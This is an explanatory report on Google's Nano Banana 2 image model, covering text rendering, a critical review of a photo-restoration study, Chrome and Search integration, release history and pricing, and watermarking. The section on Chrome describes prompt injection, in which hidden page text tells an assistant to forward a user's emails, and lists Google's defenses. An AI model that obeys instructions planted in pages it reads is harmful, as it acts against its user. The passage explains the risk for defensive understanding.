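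Localization also involves matching the style of the original lettering. *LoGAN* (2026) presents a system for redrawing film titles in other languages while keeping their design. It was tested on 42 pairs of titles involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean and 254 pairs in other languages. Pro came closer to the reference designs than the original Nano Banana on most measures, but the specialized system beat Pro in both language groups. The comparison didn't include Nano Banana 2. A general image model may not be the best tool for a film studio or a brand with distinctive lettering, even if it spells every word correctly.

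### Small print and full pages

In the model card, Google DeepMind says Nano Banana 2 is still poor at small text, long paragraphs and page-length text, and that small text is often blurry at 1K. It also recommends the model for clear text in posters and "intricate diagrams", which often need small labels, and for localized text in "several languages", which it does not name.

These limits are consistent with the high benchmark scores. LongText-Bench mainly tests passages of under 100 characters, shorter than many captions. BizGenEval includes whole paragraphs, but a poster with a few headings and sentences still has far less text than a page of a report. *UltraText Bench* lists other tests, including OCR-GenBench, that do cover full pages and dense documents.

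Larger images should help with small print, because each letter gets more pixels. The Gemini app limits free users to 1K images.

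## An experiment in photo restoration

Image restoration is the task of recovering a clean picture from one that is blurred, noisy, faded or scratched. Fidelity matters more here than in most other kinds of editing. A person who asks Nano Banana 2 to repair a damaged photograph usually has no undamaged copy to check the result against.

*Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) compares the model with four specialist restoration models. Nano Banana 2's restorations came closest to the clean originals on two of three standard measures, and 20 people gave them the highest average rating. But the model sometimes added objects or people that were not in the scene, and neither the measures nor the raters reliably detected these errors.

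### Why a sharp restoration can be wrong

Damage destroys information, so many different clean pictures could have produced the same blurred one. Suppose the blur leaves two equally likely values for one pixel: a dark 50 or a light 150, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A cautious program can choose the average, 100. It is then always wrong by 50, and the picture looks soft. A bolder program picks one of the two values, say 150. It is exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 the other half. The average squared errors are:

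- cautious guess: 50² = 2,500
- bold guess: (0² + 100²) / 2 = 5,000

The bold guess looks more like a real photograph, but its squared error is twice as large. Researchers call this conflict between looks and accuracy the perception-distortion trade-off.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with faces. If blur has removed the shape of someone's eyelids, a generative model can still draw convincing ones, but it bases them on patterns in its training pictures. According to *HDRFace* (2026), which presents a model for restoring faces, the true face remains ambiguous even to a strong model once damage has removed the features that identify a person.

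### The test pictures and the competitors

Sun and colleagues took their pictures from *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 20 restoration models. They selected 13 kinds of scene: aerial views, animal fur, architecture, cartoons, large faces, medium faces, small faces, crowds, text, hands and feet, trees and leaves, hand-drawn pictures, and fabric. They also selected seven kinds of damage: defocus blur, motion blur, digital zoom, old film, old black-and-white photos, old color photos, and surveillance footage.

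Yin and colleagues made some of the pictures by adding blur, noise and compression to clean photographs. They kept this damage fairly light so that the subjects stayed recognizable. Researchers can measure how close these restorations come to the clean versions. The other pictures have real damage and no clean version, so the experiment can't measure how faithfully Nano Banana 2 restores a real old photograph or surveillance still, which is where people most need restoration.

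The four competitors, HYPIR, PiSA-SR, TSD-SR and DiffBIR, were the top four of the 20 models in the larger study. All four use diffusion, which refines random noise into a picture. Like Nano Banana 2, they are generative models and can invent details.

### Six measures of quality

Sun and colleagues used three measures that compare the restored picture with the clean original. The simplest is PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the two pixel by pixel:

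PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the typical error in brightness levels (the square root of the average squared error). A higher PSNR is better. Nano Banana 2 scored about 22.5 decibels (dB), which gives:

e = 255 / 10^(22.5/20) ≈ 19

Its pixels were therefore typically off by about 19 levels out of 255. PSNR doesn't show where the errors are, so a picture that is slightly too bright everywhere can have the same score as one that is nearly perfect except for a badly wrong face.

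SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and patterns of small patches in two pictures. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical. LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network and compares the features the network detects, which is closer to how people judge similarity. Lower scores are better, and 0 means no difference.

The other three measures need no original. MUSIQ and MANIQA are neural networks trained on people's ratings of other pictures. CLIP-IQA uses a model that links images with words to estimate whether a picture looks more like a good photo or a bad one. All three can score a picture with real damage, but they can't detect that a restored face belongs to the wrong person, because they don't compare it with the original.

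### Results of the main comparison

| Model | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 22.54 | 0.649 | 0.222 | 68.8 | 0.394 | 0.676 |
| PiSA-SR | 22.74 | 0.633 | 0.237 | 71.3 | 0.468 | 0.681 |
| DiffBIR | 21.86 | 0.602 | 0.273 | 70.0 | 0.478 | 0.685 |
| TSD-SR | 21.44 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 72.1 | 0.479 | 0.708 |
| HYPIR | 21.31 | 0.622 | 0.240 | 67.1 | 0.407 | 0.582 |

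Nano Banana 2 had the best SSIM and LPIPS scores and came second on PSNR, just behind PiSA-SR. Their typical errors were about 19.0 and 18.6 levels, compared with about 22 for HYPIR, which came last. These are strong results for a general image editor that Google didn't present as a restoration tool.

Nano Banana 2 ranked fourth on MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA and last on MANIQA, the measures that don't use the original image. These rankings deserve little weight, because Yin and colleagues found that such measures correlate only weakly with people's ratings of restored pictures. The rank correlations were 0.36 for MANIQA, 0.38 for MUSIQ and 0.39 for CLIP-IQA. HYPIR, which people rated best of the 20 models in that study, came last on two of the three measures in this experiment.

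Nano Banana 2 did particularly well on small faces and on hands and feet, which are difficult for restoration models. For small faces, its PSNR was 23.8 dB, compared with 22.5 dB for PiSA-SR, the best specialist. It also led for hands and feet, with 26.5 dB to PiSA-SR's 25.8 dB. It had the best SSIM and LPIPS for both subjects. For pictures of text, PiSA-SR had the higher PSNR, with 21.6 dB to Nano Banana 2's 20.3 dB.

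However, Sun and colleagues also list small faces among the subjects that Nano Banana 2 is most likely to alter seriously. Both findings can be true because PSNR measures error across the whole picture, so the model could replace a small face without noticeably changing the score. A face of 64 by 64 pixels takes up only 1/256 of a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. If the error inside the face tripled from 19 levels to 57, the picture's average squared error would rise by about 3%, and PSNR would fall by only 0.13 dB.

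The measures are also weak on color. Sun and colleagues found pictures where Nano Banana 2 scored better despite visibly shifted colors, because such measures respond mainly to brightness and structure. Better measures may have to target invented detail directly. *HalluGen* (2025), a study of restored medical scans, also found that existing quality measures do not detect it.

### What the 20 raters preferred

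Sun and colleagues asked 20 people to rate the overall visual quality of the five models' versions of 20 pictures on a scale from 0 to 5. Nano Banana 2 had the highest average rating, and its ratings were fairly consistent. Like votes on public leaderboards, these ratings combine how good a picture looks with how accurate it is, and the instructions emphasized looks.

The researchers published the ratings for several pictures in which Nano Banana 2 had made a visible mistake:

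| Picture | Mistake by Nano Banana 2 | Its rating | Best specialist's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial view | Shifted colors | 4.30 | 3.50 (HYPIR and TSD-SR) |
| Building | Shifted colors | 3.75 | 3.95 (TSD-SR) |
| Face | Shifted colors | 3.40 | 4.05 (TSD-SR) |
| Scene with text | An extra person | 2.80 | 3.05 (HYPIR) |

The last picture is the most worrying. Nano Banana 2 added a person who wasn't there, but its version still received a higher average rating than those of three of the four specialists, perhaps because the raters cared more about the text, which it had restored well. Someone restoring a wedding photo would probably consider an added person a complete failure.

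The researchers chose these pictures to illustrate the weaknesses of a single overall score, so we can't infer from them how common such mistakes are. But they show that ranking first with the raters is not evidence of accuracy. A better study would show people the clean original and ask separately how good the restoration looks and whether it changed anything.

### Telling the model to keep the original content

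Specialist models can work from the damaged picture alone, but Nano Banana 2 also needs a written instruction. Sun and colleagues wrote six short prompts and six long ones. Three of each told the model to preserve the original content, and most of those also told it to preserve the identity of any people. They tried every prompt on 35 pictures and counted serious alterations, such as an added object, a badly distorted shape or a changed subject.

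Prompts without an instruction to preserve the content produced an average of 2 serious alterations each across the 35 pictures, compared with 0.5 for prompts with one. Over six prompts of each kind, that is about 12 alterations in 210 results (roughly 6%) compared with 3 (roughly 1.4%). This is the experiment's most useful finding for ordinary users, since such an instruction is easy to add.

The instruction may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts also differed in what they said about color. All six prompts without the instruction asked for better, more natural or more faithful colors, while only one of the six with it mentioned color. One of the alterations Sun and colleagues describe was turning gray photographs into color ones, which a request for natural colors could easily encourage. It is probably wise both to tell the model to keep the content and to avoid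 asking for better colors, unless new colors are welcome.

The average scores for the four groups of prompts were:

| Type of prompt | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.52 | 0.662 | 0.228 | 69.3 |
| Short, keep the content | 23.15 | 0.669 | 0.216 | 67.3 |
| Long | 22.95 | 0.668 | 0.222 | 69.4 |
| Long, keep the content | 22.86 | 0.666 | 0.221 | 68.0 |

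The instruction brought results from short prompts closer to the originals on all three measures but made almost no difference to these scores for long prompts. It lowered MUSIQ in both groups, which is consistent with the trade-off between looks and accuracy. S3, a short prompt without the instruction, scored best of all 12 prompts on every measure that doesn't need an original and worst on every measure that does. Adding or removing a sentence or two in the prompt can therefore make the same model's restorations more attractive or more accurate.

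### Do long prompts work better?

Long prompts had better averages than short ones on all six measures, but the differences are too small to support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that long prompts are consistently better. On PSNR, the long prompts averaged 22.90 dB and the short ones 22.83, which correspond to typical errors of 18.25 and 18.40 levels, a difference nobody would see.

Scores for individual prompts of about the same length differed far more. The three short prompts that asked the model to keep the content scored between 23.00 and 23.36 dB, while the three without that request scored between 21.98 and 22.92. The "long" and "short" prompts also weren't very different in length, since some long ones had 34 words and some short ones had 30.

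The comparison also used few pictures. Judging by the researchers' statistics for repeated runs, only 21 of the 35 pictures had a clean original to compare with. With so few, one or two difficult photographs could reverse a gap of 0.07 dB. Sun and colleagues show examples in which a long prompt recovered actors' names that a short one got wrong, but they chose those examples themselves. Their later advice to use concise prompts that explicitly ask for fidelity fits their numbers better than the claim about prompt length.

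They didn't follow this advice in the main comparison. They write that they used the prompt with the best overall performance in preliminary tests, but that prompt, LF3, wasn't the best of the 12 on any of the six measures. Its PSNR was second to last, at 22.27 dB. The short prompt SF3 had the highest PSNR, 23.36 dB, and the best SSIM, and it tied for the best LPIPS. Those PSNR scores correspond to typical errors of about 19.6 levels with LF3 and 17.3 with SF3.

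Among the prompts with a fidelity instruction, LF3 was also the only one that asked for enhanced colors, so some of the color shifts the researchers criticize may have come from their own prompt. Using LF3 probably hurt Nano Banana 2, which fell only 0.2 dB short of PiSA-SR on PSNR. Repeating the main comparison with SF3 would be a fairer test of the model.

### Are the results repeatable?

Nano Banana 2 can give different results for the same picture and prompt. Sun and colleagues ran four of the prompts three times on each picture. For each prompt, they used a statistical test to compare the runs on each of the six measures. Two of the 24 tests showed a significant difference, and the researchers conclude that the model is stable in most cases.

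Two significant results are about what chance would produce. At the usual 5% threshold, 24 tests would produce 1.2 false positives on average, and if the tests were independent, two or more would occur about a third of the time. But finding no difference doesn't prove stability, because of what this test measures.

The Friedman test ranks the three runs for each picture and checks whether one run tends to rank higher than the others across the pictures. There is no reason to expect this, since all three runs used the same model and prompt. Even if the model drew a different stranger's face in every run, the test would find no difference between the runs as long as the good and bad results were randomly distributed among them. To measure stability, the researchers would need to report how much the three versions of each picture differ.

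In Sun and colleagues' examples, repeated runs on the same picture produced considerably different versions, with changes to the color of the main object, the scale and the structure. They report that this usually happened with complex or badly damaged pictures, where the model has the least information and has to fill in the most.

### The kinds of mistakes

Sun and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

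- **Changed color and tone:** the objects keep their shapes, but the hue, saturation or overall tone shifts.
- **Invented content:** the model adds people, objects or structures for which the damaged picture gives no evidence. In one case it added shapes resembling flames.
- **Exaggerated detail:** something that really is in the picture becomes too strong, such as overly dense hair, excessive facial hair or heavily textured surfaces.

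Exaggerated detail is often the easiest flaw to notice because it makes the picture look unnatural. But an invented object can fit the scene perfectly, so a viewer who doesn't know the original has no reason to suspect it.

The researchers conclude that the specialist models are more conservative and keep closer to the damaged picture's structure and colors. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about Nano Banana 2. They rely mainly on selected examples, they didn't count serious alterations in the specialists' results, and the specialists had worse SSIM and LPIPS scores. Yin and colleagues found that diffusion models like these four also exaggerate, for instance by making skin too coarse or adding too many lines around lanterns and railings in a street scene. Nano Banana 2 may well invent more than the specialists do, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

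### Compared with earlier Google models

The original Nano Banana ranked 19th of the 20 models in Yin and colleagues' study. The researchers scored pictures from 0 to 4 and treated 2 as the minimum for an acceptable result. Nano Banana averaged 1.40, compared with 2.78 for HYPIR. For old color photos, Nano Banana scored 1.29 and HYPIR 2.90. For surveillance footage, the scores were 0.89 and 2.25.

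Nano Banana 2 ranked first with raters a short time later, which suggests a large improvement, especially since it beat the same four models that had led the earlier study. Part of the change may come from the studies' different methods. Yin and colleagues recruited 56 evaluators from the digital art industry and trained them to score detail, sharpness and correctness as well as overall quality. The evaluators were told to mark down invented detail. Sun and colleagues' 20 participants gave only an overall score, so they had less reason to look for invented detail.

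*Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested Pro on 14 tasks, including sharpening, removing rain and removing shadows, and found a similar conflict between looks and accuracy. In one test of enlarging low-resolution pictures, Pro scored 20.3 dB on PSNR and the best specialist model scored 24.6 dB, which correspond to typical errors of about 25 and 15 levels on a 0–255 scale. Yet Pro had the best score on NIQE, which measures how natural a picture looks without comparing it to an original.

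Pro's mistakes were similar. It turned overcast skies bright blue when removing haze, and it sharpened blurred Chinese characters into wrong or nonexistent ones. It sometimes extended a scene beyond the edges of the original, despite an instruction in the prompt not to add new elements. Extending the scene can lower PSNR sharply even if every object looks right, because the pixels no longer line up.

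Both experiments included DiffBIR, which allows a rough comparison of the two Google models. Pro scored 1.2 to 3.4 dB below DiffBIR on three sets of pictures, while Nano Banana 2 scored 0.7 dB above it. The cheaper model may restore photos more faithfully, but the experiments used different pictures, damage and prompts. Neither tested both Google models, so they provide no good evidence that Pro is worth twice the price for photo restoration.

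### Restoring a family photo

A few invented details may be acceptable in a family photo, such as redrawn leaves on a tree in the background. Most people will mind, though, if the model changes their grandmother's mouth.

In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) measured how well Nano Banana 2 preserves a face when it restores a photograph. They blurred, shrank or darkened clean photographs, had several models restore them, and used face-recognition software to compare the results with the originals. A score of 1 means the software found no difference. Nano Banana 2 averaged 0.71, slightly better than OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 0.67. The models differed little when the damage was mild, and the likeness got worse as the damage became more severe.

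Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which makes an add-on for preserving faces, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize the problem. They report that the add-on raised Nano Banana 2's score to 0.81, but the comparison is uneven. The add-on learns the person's face from other photographs, while without it Nano Banana 2 had only the damaged one. Still, it makes sense that more pictures of the person would help. A family can try the same approach by supplying other photos as reference images, although the model might then copy an expression or age from the wrong picture.

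Repeated edits are another risk. Over four successive edits, Nano Banana 2's likeness score fell from about 0.65 to 0.50, because each edit carried over the errors of the previous one. Someone who wants to remove scratches, improve the contrast and add color may get a better result by requesting all three changes at once or by starting each attempt from the original scan.

Restoring the photo more than once is also worthwhile. At March 2026 prices, three 1K versions cost about 20 cents through the Gemini API. If the shape of the nose differs between them, the model is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the model could make the same wrong guess every time. The best judge is a relative who knew the person. Ren and colleagues likewise limited the raters in their preference study to the people pictured and others who knew them.

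### Restoring a surveillance still

The same behavior is much more serious in a picture that someone might use to identify a suspect. Suppose a face in a surveillance still is 12 pixels wide and 16 high, and a model enlarges it tenfold in each direction. The face goes from 192 pixels to 19,200, so the model produces 100 pixels for each one the camera recorded. It can use the rough outline and the light and dark areas, but it has to make up most of the fine detail.

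Sun and colleagues report that long prompts recovered finer facial details in surveillance pictures than short ones did. These pictures have no clean originals, so nobody can tell whether the model recovered the details or invented them.

An invented face can cast doubt on the right person as well as point to the wrong one. Cooper and Farid (2026) describe an example in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*. After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, an AI-enhanced version of a grainy surveillance photo circulated widely, with facial features that were almost entirely invented. When the police arrested a man whose mugshot didn't seem to match it, people on social media questioned whether he was the person in the photo.

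Software has the same problem. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that applying restoration tools indiscriminately made face recognition less accurate, sometimes drastically. Zuo and colleagues judged Pro unsuitable for forensic work, and the results for Nano Banana 2 don't justify a different conclusion. Investigators should compare faces using the unedited frame. If they restore a copy for another purpose, they should record the model and settings so that others can tell which picture came from the camera.

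## Use in Chrome and other Google products

Google has put Nano Banana 2 into its Chrome browser, its search engine, and tools for making films, designs and advertisements, so people can use it without opening the Gemini app or choosing an image model. In Chrome, users can ask for changes to a picture on the web page they are reading.

### How the model reached Chrome

Gemini in Chrome is an assistant that opens in a panel beside the web page. It can summarize the page, compare products across tabs or draft an email. *The new era of browsing* (Tabriz) announced the side panel in January 2026 for macOS, Windows and Chromebook Plus, a line of laptops that run Google's operating system. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that Google added image editing with Nano Banana at the same time, for signed-in desktop users in the United States.

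Those users started with an older model because Google didn't release Nano Banana 2 until February 26. On March 11, D'Silva (2026) announced in *Expanding Chrome's AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada* that Google had built the new model into Chrome. Google was opening the panel to those three countries and adding support for more than 50 languages.

American users probably got Nano Banana 2 in Chrome between February 26 and March 11. D'Silva gave no separate date for the US, but described the model as already part of Chrome and didn't limit it to the new countries. Android Authority's *Google just rolled out Chrome's most powerful new features* also reported it as a change to the browser itself. However, D'Silva was listing what people in India, New Zealand and Canada could expect, so the post doesn't prove that Americans had the model by then.

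The new languages in which people can talk to the assistant include Hindi and seven other Indian languages, according to *Gemini in Chrome gets first international expansion* by 9to5Google's Li. A user can ask in Tamil for a poster with a Tamil slogan, but language support in the panel doesn't guarantee that the model will spell the slogan correctly.

Google later brought the panel to Australia. Google's *A smarter, more helpful AI powered Chrome arrives in Australia* describes Nano Banana 2 in the same words as the March post. The panel reached desktop users in the UK on July 14 and was due on iPhones and iPads a month later, according to *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K.* (Dsilva, 2026). Google has also added image generation to Chrome on Android phones in the US. Android Central's *Gemini's auto-browse in Chrome is finally here for Android* calls the model "Nano Banana"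 without giving a version.

### Editing a picture on a web page

An edit in Chrome takes a few steps:

1. The user opens a page with a picture on it and clicks the Gemini icon in the top right corner of the browser.
2. In the panel, the user types what should change. In the January version, people first had to share their screen with the assistant, as 9to5Google explained.
3. The model makes a new version of the picture.
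4. In the January version, tapping the result opened it in a new tab.

Previously, the user had to save the picture, open the Gemini app, upload the file and type the request. In Chrome, the user only has to type the request. Although the user doesn't upload a file, the picture almost certainly still goes to Google's servers, because Nano Banana 2 is an online service. This matters for privacy if the page is a private photo album or a confidential company document.

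D'Silva's example is furniture shopping, where people mix and match pieces before they buy. If a shop's page shows a living room with a gray sofa, a customer could ask to see the room with a green one. The model can give a good impression of the color and style, which may be all the customer wants to know.

Nano Banana 2 can't reliably show whether a sofa will fit in a room. Product photos often contain nothing that shows the sofa's size, and Google lists 3D reasoning among the model's weaknesses. The model could draw a 2.4-meter sofa in a 2-meter gap and the picture would still look natural, so the customer needs to check the fit with a tape measure.

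Showing the sofa in one's own living room is even harder, because the model needs pictures of both the room and the sofa. Li reported that requests can use up to ten open tabs as context, but neither Li nor D'Silva explains whether one edit can combine pictures from two tabs. Some shoppers may therefore still have to upload both photos in the Gemini app.

Chrome also makes it easier to alter other people's pictures, since most images on the web belong to someone else. In its developer guide, Google reminds users to make sure they have the rights to any image they upload, but someone who edits a picture without uploading a file may not think of that rule. In February, the Jamaica Gleaner raised a separate concern that wider access through the browser could make it even harder to tell real pictures from fabricated ones.

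### Who can use it

According to Google's *Gemini in Chrome is coming to Chromebook Plus devices* (2026), users in the US had to be at least 18 and signed in to the Gemini app. They didn't need a paid plan for image editing, but Google reserved "auto browse", which lets the assistant log into websites and shop for the user, for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

The March expansion covered desktop computers and iOS. At first, people with Android phones could open Gemini by holding the power button while using Chrome, but they didn't have the panel in the browser.

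The assistant is on by default for organizations that use Google Workspace. Administrators can switch it off for the whole organization, a department or a group, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026). It stays off if they had already disabled the Gemini app or Gemini in Chrome. Google began this rollout on March 10, a day before the public announcement, and warned that it could take more than 15 days to reach everyone.

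If an employer in Canada made no decision about the feature, its staff would therefore have an image editor that can work on any page they have open. This is harmless for most offices, but a hospital or law firm would probably want to decide first which pictures its staff may send to an outside service.

### Malicious instructions hidden in web pages

An assistant that reads web pages can come across text that someone wrote to manipulate it. This is called prompt injection. For example, a recipe page might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The user sees only the recipe, but the assistant also reads the hidden text and could mistake it for the user's request.

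D'Silva describes several defenses:

- Google trained its models to recognize known threats, including prompt injection.
- The assistant asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as sending an email or adding an event to a calendar.
- Google tests the defenses with automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the system to find weaknesses.
- Chrome updates itself, so fixes reach users quickly.

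Confirmation is probably the most dependable of these, because it can stop an attack even after it has misled the model, but it relies on the user reading the message before clicking. Training on known threats helps less against new ones, and D'Silva doesn't say how many attacks get through.

Hidden text is likely to do little damage if someone only edits a picture. It might cause the model to add a logo or change a product's color, and the user would have a chance to notice. The rest of the assistant poses a greater risk because the same panel can work with Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A Workspace administrator who wants staff to have the image editor also has to consider those connections, because the switch Google describes controls the whole assistant.

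### Search, Flow and Google Ads

At the February launch, Raisinghani announced the model for AI Mode in Google Search, which answers questions in a conversation rather than with a list of links, and for Lens, which lets people search with a photo or their phone's camera. Google also added 141 countries and territories and eight languages. People can use both features in the Google app and in web browsers.

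Google's sample picture from AI Mode is the pencil sketch of a pufferfish nest. It illustrates a problem with putting an image generator into a search engine, because someone using Search may want to know what the nest looks like rather than see the artist's impression they would expect from a drawing app. Raisinghani recommended Nano Banana Pro for work that needs the greatest factual accuracy, but Google put the cheaper Nano Banana 2 into Search.

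Nano Banana 2 became the default image model in Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool. Some Flow features use credits, but generating images with Nano Banana 2 uses none for all users. The samples from Flow show a baby kangaroo sailing in a lilac raincoat, drinking coffee in a café, relaxing on a hotel bed in a bathrobe and jumping in an inflatable castle. Each prompt includes the same hat, which the model has to keep consistent from shot to shot.

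Google Ads uses the model to suggest material while an advertiser sets up a campaign, so advertisers may see AI-generated images without asking for them. Raisinghani doesn't report how often advertisers accept the suggestions or whether the resulting ads perform better.

In May, Google added Google Pics, an image editor for Workspace that competes with the design tools Canva and Adobe Express, according to The Next Web's *Google announces Pics, a Workspace-native AI image generator* (2026). It used Nano Banana 2 at first. Users can move, resize or translate one element of a picture, such as a poster's title, without regenerating the whole image, which is a common frustration with editing by prompt.

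### Availability and actual use

These launches show that Google could offer the model widely and cheaply. Google would be unlikely to make it free in Flow or add it to Search if it expected each image to be slow or expensive to generate. It also trusted the model enough to offer it to advertisers, its most important customers.

Google gave no number of users or images for Nano Banana 2 when it announced the model for Chrome, Search, Flow and Google Ads. The only usage figure in Raisinghani's post is for a tool that checks whether pictures came from Google's AI. The 5 billion images reported in October 2025 were made with the original Nano Banana, and the Gemini app's 750 million monthly users include people who never make a picture.

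Even a high usage figure would be hard to interpret, because Nano Banana 2 was the default in the Gemini app and in Flow, so most people who used it there hadn't compared it with anything. Better evidence, which Google presumably has, would be how often people keep an edited picture, ask for another attempt or, if they are subscribers, redo it with Nano Banana Pro.

### From preview to general availability

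Nano Banana 2 was the current model of its line for just over seven months. Google records the main steps for developers in the release notes for the Gemini API:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Google releases Nano Banana 2 as a preview |
| May 28 | Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro become generally available |
| June 25 | Google's shutdown date for the preview versions of both |
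| June 30 | Google releases Nano Banana 2 Lite |
| October 6 | Google releases Nano Banana 2.1 and marks Nano Banana 2 as deprecated |

A preview is an early release that Google may change or withdraw at short notice. General availability means Google considers the model ready for products that customers depend on. The Gemini app and Flow had been using Nano Banana 2 by default for 13 weeks before Google made it generally available to developers.

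On May 28, Google also added video input. Developers whose software used the preview then had four weeks to switch to the new version by changing the model's name in their code. This takes a minute for a small program, but a company with several products would also want to check that its prompts still produced acceptable pictures.

### Nano Banana 2 Lite

Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite, its fastest image model, for people who need many pictures quickly. *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) reports that edits may take slightly longer than new pictures.

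Lite is more a replacement for the original Nano Banana than for Nano Banana 2. Google recommends that developers still using the original move to Lite, which is faster, cheaper and better. But it warns that it didn't optimize Lite for requests with several reference images or for a long series of edits, the tasks for which a developer would have chosen Nano Banana 2.

Gerstenhaber quotes several customers, including the design company Figma, which uses Lite for rapid drafts. Manus, which makes AI agents, tested Lite for illustrating slides and web pages, and its co-founder Tao Zhang said the quality came close to the full Nano Banana 2. Google chose these quotations for an advertisement. Its own tests found a clear gap between the two models on harder edits, but illustrations for routine slides may not need the better model.

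Google also made Lite available in the Gemini app, Flow, AI Mode and Google Ads. So from the end of June, knowing that one of these products had "Nano Banana 2" was no longer enough to tell which model had made a particular picture.

### Nano Banana 2.1

Nano Banana 2.1 became generally available on October 6, without the three-month preview its predecessor had. The improvements Google listed included better visual quality, text and very wide pictures, closer adherence to prompts, and more consistent characters over several edits. In Google's own tests, 2.1 scored higher than both Nano Banana 2 and Pro, though Google's developer guide still ranked Pro highest.

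Loupia (2026), in *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, reported that developers now paid half as much per image, but the saving is smaller for requests with many reference images, because Google raised the price of input. Suppose a developer supplies 14 reference images at 1,120 tokens each and asks for one 1K picture. If 2.1 counts reference images in the same way, the costs before any thinking are:

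- Nano Banana 2: 15,680 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 + $0.067 ≈ $0.075
- Nano Banana 2.1: 15,680 × $1.50 / 1,000,000 + $0.034 ≈ $0.058

The developer saves about 23%, not 50%. Someone who makes pictures from short written prompts gets nearly the full discount.

Google lists 1K, 2K and 4K as the sizes for 2.1, so it seems to have dropped the 512-pixel size that Nano Banana 2 introduced. Few developers will miss it, because a 1K image from 2.1 has four times as many pixels and costs $0.034, compared with $0.045 for a 512-pixel image from Nano Banana 2.

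The new price also removed Lite's main financial advantage over the larger model. A 1K image now costs $0.034 with either model, although total costs can still differ because of charges for input and thinking. Lite is still faster, and Google still recommends it when speed and cost matter most.

### The models in use now

Loupia reported on October 7 that Google had deployed Nano Banana 2.1 in the Gemini app and AI Mode, with finer control over edits to one part of a photo. Schwartz (2026), in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search*, had already found it working in AI Mode on the day of the release.

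Google Pics switched nearly six weeks later. The rollout began on November 16 and could take three days, according to Gangwar. Google said the new model was almost as fast as the old one in Pics and produced cleaner text. Pics requires certain paid or institutional plans, including Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra and several business editions of Workspace. People with free accounts already had 2.1 in the Gemini app when the Pics rollout began.

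It is less certain which model Chrome now uses. In July, Dsilva still named Nano Banana 2 as the model in the side panel, and the October reports by Loupia and Schwartz mention the Gemini app and AI Mode but not Chrome. Google may have updated the panel at the same time, since it is another way to reach the Gemini assistant, but the delay with Pics shows that Google doesn't move all its products at once. Nano Banana 2 is the last model Google has clearly confirmed for Chrome.

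The Gemini app no longer edits photos with Nano Banana 2, the model that raters judged in the restoration experiment and that Google compared with Pro in February. Those results therefore may not show what to expect from the app today. App users can't switch back to Nano Banana 2, but developers can still use it because they specify the model by name in their software, and Nano Banana 2 still has its own name.

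### When Google will retire Nano Banana 2

Google has not announced a shutdown date for Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini API. An earlier version of its developer schedule reportedly allowed a shutdown from October 29, 2026, but that date no longer applies. When Google deprecated the model on October 6, it told developers to move to 2.1 and said there was "no shutdown date announced". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notices, lists no shutdown or forced switch to 2.1 between October 27 and December 3.

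For businesses that use the model through Google Cloud, Google gives a retirement date of "May 28, 2027 or later", at least a year after general availability. Google Cloud and the Gemini API are separate services with separate schedules, so the two statements don't contradict each other. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked about a similar case, in which Google Cloud listed October 20, 2026 for a language model and the API documentation listed no date.

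Cloud customers can therefore plan on having Nano Banana 2 until late May 2027. API developers have no such assurance, and Google has sometimes given them little warning. In late September, it set an October 22 shutdown date, about three weeks away, for three video models that previously had none, according to the changelog in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). In August, however, it withdrew the shutdown dates it had listed for three Gemini 2.5 language models.

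Google sometimes redirects requests instead of ending a service. It deprecated the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash on October 8, eight weeks after releasing it, and immediately began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google did this with Nano Banana 2, a developer's program would probably keep working, but the pictures and the bill would change. An online shop that had approved a particular look for its product photos might notice the switch only when new pictures stopped matching the old ones.

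Google still listed the original Nano Banana for developers in October 2026, more than a year after its release and seven months after Nano Banana 2 replaced it in the Gemini app.

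## Watermarks, safety checks and misuse

Google puts two hidden marks on pictures from Nano Banana 2 so that people can tell that AI made them. It also tests and filters the model to keep out material such as hate speech and sexual content. In July 2026, reporters were still able to use the model to make realistic satellite pictures of explosions and floods that never happened. The marks can show that AI made such pictures, but only if a viewer checks for them.

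### SynthID: a signal in the pixels

SynthID, Google's watermark, is a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but Google's detector can recognize. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it doesn't disappear when someone renames the file or takes a screenshot.

To check a picture, a signed-in user uploads it to the Gemini app and asks whether Google's AI made it. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, each user gets about ten image checks a day, and a screenshot should be cropped closely around the picture.

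If the detector finds the watermark, Google's AI made or edited at least part of the picture. That doesn't make the picture false. Someone who uses the model to remove a trash can from a real vacation photo gets a watermarked file, and so does a family that uses it to restore an old portrait. The detector's result doesn't show which details the model changed or invented.

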